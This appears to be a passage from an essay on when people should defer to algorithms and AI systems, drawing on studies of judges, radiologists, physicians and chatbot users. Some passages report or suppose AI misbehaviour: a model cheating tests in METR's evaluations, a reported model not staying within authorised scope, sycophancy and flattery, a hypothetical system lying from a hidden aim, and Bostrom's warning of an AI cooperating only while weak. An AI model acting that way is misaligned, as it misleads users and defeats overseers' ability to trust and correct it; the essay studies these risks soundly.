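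This minority is good evidence that people should sometimes weigh a better source against their own reasons. The algorithm was more accurate than most of the judges using it, but some had information it lacked and used that information well. This does little to justify a judge's own overrides, though, unless she has some reason to think she is one of the 10 per cent. The better judges had about as many years of experience as the others but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. Most of Angelova and colleagues' estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to show who belonged to which group. Without better evidence about herself, a judge should assume that her overrides probably do harm.

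Doctors also depart from rules that do well on average. Angelova and colleagues cite Abaluck and others, who found that most departures from guidelines for treating atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, had no measurable justification. They also cite Finkelstein and others, who found that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients, perhaps because they know more. Both findings could be true, since a doctor may have better information about a relative than about a stranger.

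A judge may follow an algorithm's recommendation without believing it. Albright studied a period in which bail judges received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not others. Recommendations to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in marginal cases. Albright thinks this may be partly because a judge faces less blame for a mistake if she followed the recommendation.

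### Radiologists and AI predictions

People can misuse a good source without openly rejecting it, though this is harder to count than overrides. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz gave professional radiologists X-rays to read, with or without an AI system's predictions and with or without information about the patient's history. According to Angelova and colleagues' summary, the predictions did not make correct decisions more likely on average unless the radiologists also had the information about the patient's history.

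Agarwal and colleagues traced this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI predictions too little weight, as people usually do with advice. They also treated the predictions as independent of their own readings, although both were based largely on the same X-ray.

Suppose a radiologist starts with even odds that a patient has pneumonia, and a shadow on the X-ray moves her to 3 to 1 in favour. The AI system also starts from even odds and reaches 4 to 1, mostly because of the same shadow. If she treats the two opinions as independent, she will multiply the odds and get 12 to 1, or about 92 per cent. But if the system has already taken account of everything she saw, she should adopt its odds of 4 to 1, or 80 per cent. Multiplying would count the shadow twice, which is the mistake preemptionists fear a patient will make with her father's heart attack.

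Agarwal and colleagues concluded that unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, it is usually best to give each case to either the AI system or a radiologist working alone, rather than to a radiologist assisted by AI. This supports preemption as a policy for people who weigh evidence badly. But somebody still has to decide which cases the radiologist should take, and that requires knowing where she is more likely to be right than the AI. A justified override requires the same knowledge.

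### From prediction tools to language models

Radiology was fairly typical. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured how well people and AI each did alone and how well they did together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by a fairly small 0.23 standard deviations. It tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, but adding a person tended to make the results worse when the AI was better.

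This second pattern is closer to the patient's situation, since she is the weaker judge. People who are better than the AI can often recognise its bad suggestions, but people who are worse are likely to reject some of its good ones. Most of the experiments, however, used older systems that gave a prediction with little or no explanation. People can question a language model, as the patient can question her cardiologist, and this might help them weigh its answers.

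In the early trials, people who could use a language model as they saw fit did little better than people without one. Goh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 physicians written cases to diagnose. Those who could use GPT-4 had a median score of 76 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for those who used only conventional resources. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who didn't use it, so those with access would have done much better by copying its answers.

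A second trial had a more encouraging result. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), Goh and colleagues asked 92 physicians how they would manage patients, a task that often has no single correct answer. Physicians with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it, and about as high as GPT-4 alone. Unlike in the first trial, physicians with GPT-4 did not appear to lose accuracy by using their own judgement, but there was no sign that they gained any. The trial was too small to rule out a moderate difference between them and GPT-4 alone in either direction.

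Laypeople fared worse in a trial that Bean and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. The researchers gave 1,298 members of the public descriptions of medical problems. Three language models given the same descriptions directly identified a relevant condition in about 95 per cent of cases. People who used those models did so in fewer than 35 per cent, no better than people who used whatever sources they liked. Some of the model users left out important details when they described the problem, and others failed to pick out the right suggestion among the model's. Few of them had consciously overruled a better judge.

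Newer models have overtaken the ones tested in these trials, so the trial scores are a poor guide to what doctors and patients could achieve today. Overriding a better model is less likely to improve accuracy, because the person will be right in fewer of the remaining disagreements. But a doctor who has examined the patient may still know something missing from the prompt. She would do best to add it and see whether the model's answer changes.

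### Questions without a known answer

All these studies need a way to score people's answers. Students can check the year the Suez Canal opened, and a firm knows how long a worker stayed. This kind of comparison is much harder when people disagree about what counts as a good answer.

Bail decisions are unusually easy to score because the law gives judges only one aim. At sentencing, as Angelova and colleagues note, judges may have several aims, while the algorithm may predict only outcomes relevant to some of them. A judge who overrules it might be a bad predictor, or she might be considering something it leaves out. Even for bail, somebody has to decide how many people a city should detain to prevent one more offence. Angelova and colleagues deliberately left that question open by comparing each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate.

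The studies also don't measure understanding. People who estimated calories without knowing which food they were judging were more accurate than those who knew, but they couldn't have learned anything about that food. Similarly, a physician who copies a model's diagnosis may score better without learning how to recognise the disease next time. Most advice-taking experiments leave little room for this sort of learning. In 111 of the 129 datasets that Bailey and colleagues combined, people dealt with their advisers only through a computer and usually saw just a number.

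## When it is reasonable to defer to AI systems

The patient might also ask an AI system whether her heart is causing the pain. Suppose she enters her symptoms, her family history and the results of her ECG and blood test, and the system estimates the chance at 5 per cent, the same as her cardiologist. She has good reason to adopt that figure from him. Whether she has as much reason to adopt it from the system depends on whether a machine can be an epistemic authority, and on how well current systems meet the conditions for reasonable deference.

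### Whether a machine can be an authority

Most accounts of testimony require the speaker to intend to communicate something. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (Bell, 2026) points out that current AI systems probably have no intentions. On these accounts, then, they probably can't testify. They probably have no beliefs either, so it is hard to see how anyone could adopt a belief because an AI system holds it.

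Rico Hauswald responds in *Artificial Epistemic Authorities* (2025) by widening the concept of an authority. According to Bell, Hauswald finds that people already defer to some sources that don't testify or have no beliefs. In *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025), Lange also thinks that an authority must be reliable and in a superior position, but need not have beliefs. Some systems detect diseases on scans more accurately than doctors do, and the gap between such a system and its user can be as wide as that between an expert and a layperson. Lange adds that AI systems already seem to serve as authorities, which gives us reason to reject accounts that require beliefs. This argument is too quick, because a thermometer also gives people better information than they could get by guessing, but few of us would call it an authority.

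Ferrario, Facchini and Termine, in *Experts or Authorities?* (2024), deny that AI systems can have genuine expertise, because expertise requires understanding. Kerasidou and Kerasidou, in *Epistemic authority and medical AI* (2025), summarise this account as saying that someone who understands can recognise that a claim is true, appreciate why its truth matters and act on it. But Ferrario and his co-authors think that a person who successfully makes an AI system part of her thinking forms a hybrid agent with it, which can be both an expert and an authority. A cardiologist who knows when her ECG software tends to go wrong might be an example.

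These positions are closer than they look, because an authority need not be an expert. Croce's ski instructor, who memorised 10,000 answers about physiology, isn't an expert, but he would be a good person to ask any of the questions they answer. Majszak and Sartori (2026) similarly argue in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority* that people who compare AI to human experts want to show that it can be a source of authority and trust, not that it is an expert.

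Kerasidou and Kerasidou have a different objection. They follow Popowicz, who thinks a doctor's authority comes from the method of inquiry she has learned, not from anything special about her. They argue that medicine tries to establish causes, whereas machine learning finds correlations in large amounts of data without any theory of what produces them. They conclude that medical AI should remain a tool, like a stethoscope or a scanner, under the authority of medical practice.

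The philosopher Alex John London argues that doctors often don't know why their treatments work either. Lithium stabilises people's moods, for example, but nobody fully understands how. Kerasidou and Kerasidou answer that medicine at least tries to close such gaps, for instance through randomised trials. But a randomised trial of lithium shows that it works without explaining how. Researchers can run the same kind of trial on an AI tool, and good results would support the tool by medicine's own method.

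Their objection is stronger when the patient asks about causes. If people who take a certain drug die younger, a system that only finds correlations may advise her against the drug, although those people may have died younger because they were already more ill. The objection also applies better to a program that reads scans than to a language model, which can draw on the results of trials.

If an authority is a source in a substantially better position than you to answer a question, some AI systems are probably authorities for some people on some questions. Anyone who thinks only a being with a mind can be in a position to know may prefer Bell's suggestion, which is to treat an AI system as if it were a human testifier when deciding whether to rely on it, while watching for places where the comparison fails.

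### Rejecting a source that nobody can slight

The comparison seems to fail for promises and responsibility. The cardiologist takes responsibility for what he tells the patient, and he may have a complaint if she dismisses him unfairly. According to the article *AI assertion*, nobody can assert anything unless other people can sanction them for it. Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, argues that language models cannot be epistemic authorities if they cannot take responsibility and nobody can hold them accountable.

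If an authority is someone in a better position to know, then someone you can't hold accountable can still be an authority. Suppose a passing mechanic leaves an unsigned note on your windscreen, warning you that your brake fluid is leaking. You can't hold her accountable because you will never find out who she was, but she still knew more about your brakes than you did.

Accountability matters partly because it makes people careful. A cardiologist who could lose his licence has a reason to check the ECG twice. An AI system has no licence to lose, so the company that built it or the hospital that uses it has to be held accountable instead. If nobody is accountable for its mistakes, the patient lacks one of the usual reasons to expect it to be reliable.

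The patient may insult her cardiologist by demoting him, but she probably can't insult an AI system. She can ignore it out of prejudice without wronging it. If the system was reliable, though, ignoring it would be a mistake, and she would be the one to suffer for it. She might also wrong people such as the researchers who tested the system if she dismissed their results out of prejudice.

People can also rely on a system they claim not to trust. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) found that students trusted human experts more than AI systems but relied on the AI systems more. The students thought the systems made things up and were weak at mathematics, but they could reach them easily and ask questions anonymously. We would therefore have to look at what someone does with a system's answers, as well as what she says about it, to find out whether she really rejects its standing.

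### Why the old objections might grow stronger

Lange uses the term *AI preemptionism* for the view that the output of a recognised artificial authority should replace the user's own reasons. It rests on the same track-record argument as Zagzebski's preemptionism. Lange thinks the view may seem even more attractive for AI, because machines don't get tired and have no careers to protect. But the companies that build them have commercial interests.

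Lange nevertheless rejects AI preemptionism, because he thinks that three familiar objections to preemption become stronger when the authority is a machine:

- **The authority may have missed something.** A system with an excellent record can seem infallible, so users may assume that it has already considered their reasons when it hasn't.
- **People can defer to the wrong source.** Members of a cult may at least notice that their leader hesitates or contradicts himself. Lange thinks AI systems give fewer such signs, and they can also shape what people see and read without their noticing.
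- **People lose good reasons of their own.** A doctor who adopts a human colleague's diagnosis can usually work out roughly how he reached it. If she adopts the output of an opaque system, she gives up her own reasons and gets none in return.

Lange's first worry has some experimental support. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found that people tended to rely heavily on an AI adviser from the start, and relied on it less only after seeing evidence that it was wrong.

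The other two worries depend more on the kind of system. A program that only labels a scan "pneumonia" gives a doctor no reasoning to question. A language model can give reasons, express uncertainty and answer follow-up questions, so it does more to replace the doctor's reasons than Lange allows. But the reasons it gives may not be the ones that produced its answer.

### Whether Lange's rule differs from preemption

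In place of preemption, Lange proposes what he calls a total evidence view of AI deference. A user should withhold or reconsider her deference if any of the following is true:

1. The question lies outside the area in which people have validated the system.
2. There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same errors.
3. A human or AI authority of comparable reliability disagrees with it.
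4. The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly didn't consider.

Otherwise, she defers.

Suppose the patient has told the system about her father's heart attack and none of the four grounds applies. The system's estimate is 5 per cent. If deferring means adopting this figure, she gives her father's heart attack no further weight, as Zagzebski would recommend. If it means giving the estimate a lot of weight while keeping her own reasons, she might end up at 8 per cent. But then it is unclear why Lange needs his list, since on an ordinary total evidence view every relevant reason always counts, not only those the system has missed.

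The first reading fits the rule better, and under it a preemptionist could accept all four grounds. Constantin and Grundmann already allow a layperson to use evidence that the authority lacks, and confine preemption to the authority's field. Grundmann lets her reject an authority when others disagree. A system that keeps making the same errors may not be an authority. Lange's rule is therefore very close to the restricted form of preemption.

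Lange's account also treats deference as all or nothing, whereas evidence comes in degrees. When the patient remembers that the pain comes on when she climbs stairs, Lange's fourth ground tells her to withhold or reconsider her deference, but not what to believe instead. When her cardiologist lacked the same evidence, it justified moving only from 5 per cent to about 17, so she would do far worse by going back to 90 per cent than by ignoring the stairs. Lange sensibly suggests giving the system the new information and asking it again. The patient would then defer to it about what the stairs mean, much as one defers to Elga's guru.

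The rule still differs from simple obedience because someone has to keep checking for the four grounds. Lange thinks this will help doctors and other specialists keep their skills. He also thinks it provides an argument for human oversight that doesn't depend on moral or political values, since somebody has to notice when a system is mistaken or working outside its field. This argument depends on how well people notice those problems. If they mostly override correct answers, as most of the bail judges did, their oversight makes the results less accurate, and we would need another reason to keep it.

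### Bostrom's principle and honesty

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom proposed a principle of epistemic deference, which says that a future superintelligence would probably have truer beliefs than ours on most topics, so we should defer to its opinion whenever feasible. He used the principle to argue that people shouldn't try to write a final list of values for such a machine, and might do better to have it work out what they would want if they knew more and thought more clearly.

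The principle concerns what the superintelligence *believes*, but people would have only what it told them. Hexsel drew the same distinction when defending preemption against the case of the lying doctor. Suppose a system knows the answer to 99 per cent of yes-or-no medical questions, but there is a 10 per cent chance that it has some aim that leads it to give the opposite of the answer it has reached. Its statements will then be right only about 89 per cent of the time:

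0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.892

An honest cardiologist who is right 90 per cent of the time would be a slightly better source than the AI system, although he knows much less. Greater knowledge doesn't solve this problem, because when the system is misleading people, the more it knows, the more often its statements are false.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* also warns that an AI system might cooperate while it is weak and stop once it is strong enough to get its own way. In that case, a record of honest answers to questions that people could check would be weak evidence that its other answers were honest. Bostrom's qualification that we should defer "whenever feasible" is therefore important, because we can defer to a superintelligence's beliefs only if we have some way of finding out what they are.

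His use of the principle also depends on deferring about values, where nobody can independently check who judges well. A person could accept that a machine knew far more chemistry than she did and still doubt that it was a better judge of how people should live.

### How current systems meet the conditions

No current system is a superintelligence of the kind Bostrom had in mind, but people already ask AI systems about almost everything. Lange thinks few of these systems qualify as authorities, because an AI authority needs sustained accuracy in its field, continuing checks on its reliability and some way for users to notice when it goes wrong. He thinks a few narrow tools for reading medical images come close. Whether it is reasonable to defer to a general system depends on the question.

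**Track records.** METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks a model completes half the time, judged by how long they take a skilled person. The results it reported in June 2026 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol varied widely depending on how it scored runs in which the model cheated, and METR didn't regard them as robust. A programmer who wants working software should count a run as a failure if the model passes the test without doing the task, but the same run may show that the model is very capable. METR was trying to measure ability, but the programmer also needs to know how often the model does what she asks.

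A system's good record on one kind of question may also be weak evidence of its reliability on another. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) warn in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* against assuming that a system good at one narrow task is good at neighbouring ones. A model that detects pneumonia on chest scans may miss rarer diseases on the same scans. The assumption would be fairly safe for a human radiologist, because her training also covered the rarer diseases.

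Users could in principle build up their own record of how often an AI system is right. Jones and colleagues tested this by giving people 30 two-option questions about science, logic and probability, and then having them discuss five of these with an AI assistant. Students in an earlier test had got only 47 per cent of the questions right. Some assistants always argued for the right answer and others always for the wrong one. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, assistants with a record of being right persuaded them 67 per cent of the time, and assistants with a record of being wrong persuaded them 21 per cent of the time. When participants didn't learn the answers, the assistants that had always been wrong persuaded them 48 per cent of the time, compared with 38 per cent for those that had always been right.

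So people can learn whom to trust only if they can find out who was right without relying on the adviser. The patient usually won't get such feedback. Even if her pain fades, she may never know whether the system was right about its cause. She would do better to rely on tests of the system that other people have run on many cases like hers.

**Claims that anyone can check.** In October 2026, OpenAI published *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* and released 722 manuscripts that one of its unreleased models had written. Many came with proofs in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step. According to The Next Web, OpenAI says the results without such proofs could contain errors.

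If Lean has checked a proof, nobody needs to trust the model to accept it, though a mathematician still has to make sure that the formal statement matches the claim in the manuscript. A reader who believes an unchecked result because it is in the collection is deferring to the model. The checked proofs give her some reason to do so, much as correct eclipse predictions give people a reason to trust astronomers. But results that are easier to formalise may also be easier to get right, so the unchecked manuscripts may contain a larger share of errors than the checked ones.

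A computer can't check the answers to most questions people ask AI systems, such as whether a patient's heart is healthy, by formal proof.

If AI systems have no beliefs, they can't be sincere in the sense of telling you what they believe. The nearest equivalent is for their output to reflect the best answer they can reach, undistorted by any other aim. In September 2026, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model didn't reliably stay within the scope people had authorised.

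The tests are evidence that OpenAI's training hadn't reliably made the model do what its developers intended. A model that goes beyond its instructions may still answer questions truthfully, just as an over-eager assistant who reorganises your files without asking may. But if the developers couldn't rely on the model to keep to its task, users need separate evidence that it gives its best answer when nobody can check.

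A more familiar problem is sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with the user. Bell lists it among the features that affect whether people are justified in relying on these systems. Sycophancy makes it harder to follow the advice to tell an authority about any evidence it lacks. If the patient says, "But it hurts on the stairs, so it must be my heart," and the system raises its figure, she can't tell whether it responded to the pain on the stairs or to her insistence. She could open a new conversation and describe that pain along with her other symptoms, without saying what she thinks the cause is.

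**Agreement.** She might ask a second system whether it agrees. Hauswald calls choosing between two AI systems that disagree the "subject/2-AI" problem, and it closely resembles Goldman's problem of choosing between two experts. How much agreement counts again depends on how independent the sources are. Asking the same model twice is more like asking one doctor to repeat himself than getting a second opinion, although a different answer would be a warning. Models from different companies may have learned the same mistake from the same websites. Her cardiologist is more likely to make different mistakes, so his agreement with the system probably counts for more than another system's.

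Goldman's warning about quick, smooth replies applies even more to AI systems. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. A source that persuasive can also make false claims sound convincing.

Jones and colleagues found limited evidence that truth gives a persuader any advantage. Arguing for the right answer made assistants more successful only when the participant had started out very confident. Flattery was the strategy most closely associated with success. In the experiment comparing AI and human advisers, participants trusted the AI advisers 83 per cent of the time and the human ones 65 per cent. If the patient changes her mind after a long and pleasant conversation with a chatbot, she should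 ask whether she would have done so if she had seen only the system's answer and its track record.

### What displayed reasoning does to deference

Many AI systems now show users a series of reasoning steps, or a summary of them, before answering. This "chain of thought" looks like an expert thinking aloud. It might help a layperson judge whether to believe the answer, but it might also make her too ready to believe it.

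Lack and colleagues argued in November 2026 that asking AI models for reasons encourages misplaced deference. Their paper is a conceptual argument, not an experiment. They think that phrases such as "on reconsidering the evidence" make a system seem to have a mind, but that people defer to it only when they also think it knows more than they do. The popular image of computers as precise and objective encourages that belief. In an earlier study they cite, some participants saw an AI explanation that contradicted known medical facts and concluded that "the model must know something I don't". Lack and colleagues want AI literacy training to warn people against asking models for reasons.

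The steps a model displays are an unreliable guide to how good its answer is. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) tested models that the researchers had trained on school mathematics. On the hardest problems, 31.6 per cent of the correct answers came with invalid reasoning. Useful reasoning may still have taken place inside the model, as the paper points out, but a reader who rejected every answer with faulty steps would reject many correct ones.

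Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested the effect on users in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They recruited about 25 people who had finished secondary school for each version of the experiment, and showed each person eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1 to difficult science and mathematics problems. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants earned a bonus for each answer they correctly judged right or wrong.

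| What participants saw with the question | Right answers they accepted | Wrong answers they accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The answer and the full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| The answer and a summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| The answer and an argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| The answer and arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw the full reasoning accepted many more of the right answers than people who saw the answer alone, and almost exactly the same share of the wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that were wrong, which was the study's measure of false trust, was 41.9 per cent with the full reasoning and 47.3 per cent with the answer alone. These figures don't support the researchers' conclusion that displayed reasoning makes people more likely to accept answers whether or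 not they are right. Each group also made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so the lower figure for arguments on both sides could easily be due to chance.

Feeling that you have followed an AI's reasoning is poor evidence that its answer is right. Participants who said that the full reasoning had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer judged 87 per cent of the answers correct, but only 56 per cent of the answers they accepted were correct.

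Another study from November 2026, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, found that people who made more use of an AI system's explanations reported relying on the system more, while those who used the underlying evidence reported relying on it less. This doesn't show that explanations cause reliance, because distrust may lead people to check the evidence. One participant said, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

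It would therefore be premature to stop asking AI systems for reasons. The patient can check the displayed reasoning as an argument, though she can't rely on it as an account of how the system reached its answer. If the system says that a normal troponin result counts against a recent heart attack, she can look this up or ask her cardiologist, and she will have learned something regardless of how the system produced the sentence. She could also ask for the best case against the answer. If she can't check any of the steps, they should add very little to her confidence.

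### Believing a system and letting it decide

If the patient has good evidence that the system is right about hearts more often than her cardiologist, she should, other things being equal, believe its assessment of her heart. But that doesn't mean the hospital should let the system discharge her, order an operation or change her prescriptions without anyone's approval.

Dorst and colleagues proved that totally trusting an expert is equivalent to preferring to let the expert decide, where letting the expert decide means choosing whichever option looks best given the expert's *credences* and your own values. This result does not extend to an AI system with the power to act, because such a system chooses for itself. It may give too little weight to what the patient cares about, or do something that wasn't among the options.

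Suppose doctors make 10,000 decisions and get 500 wrong, while an AI system would get only 100 wrong. There will be 100 mistakes whether the doctors adopt the system's judgements and carry out the decisions themselves or the system acts alone. But suppose that, when acting alone, the system also does something unauthorised on 10 occasions, each as harmful as 50 ordinary mistakes. The total harm then equals that of 600 mistakes, which is worse than if the doctors had never used the system. The tests of GPT-6.1 Astra matter most here because they examined what the model did, not whether its answers were true.

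Institutions have already begun to hand some decisions over to AI systems. Kerasidou and Kerasidou report that the UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence has approved an AI system that can detect skin cancer autonomously. Lack and colleagues describe a mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in which an AI model rather than a person reviews generated code by default. They also worry that people who remain involved may do little more than approve the system's output.

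Human approval can therefore be poor protection, and it may be safer to limit what the system can do. A hospital could let it order blood tests but not operations, and keep a record of every order so that someone can reverse the bad ones.

It can also be reasonable to let an AI system make a decision without believing its estimates. If a blood test is cheap and harmless, a hospital might let the system order one whenever its estimate of the chance of heart disease is above 5 per cent, even if the doctors think these estimates are far too high.
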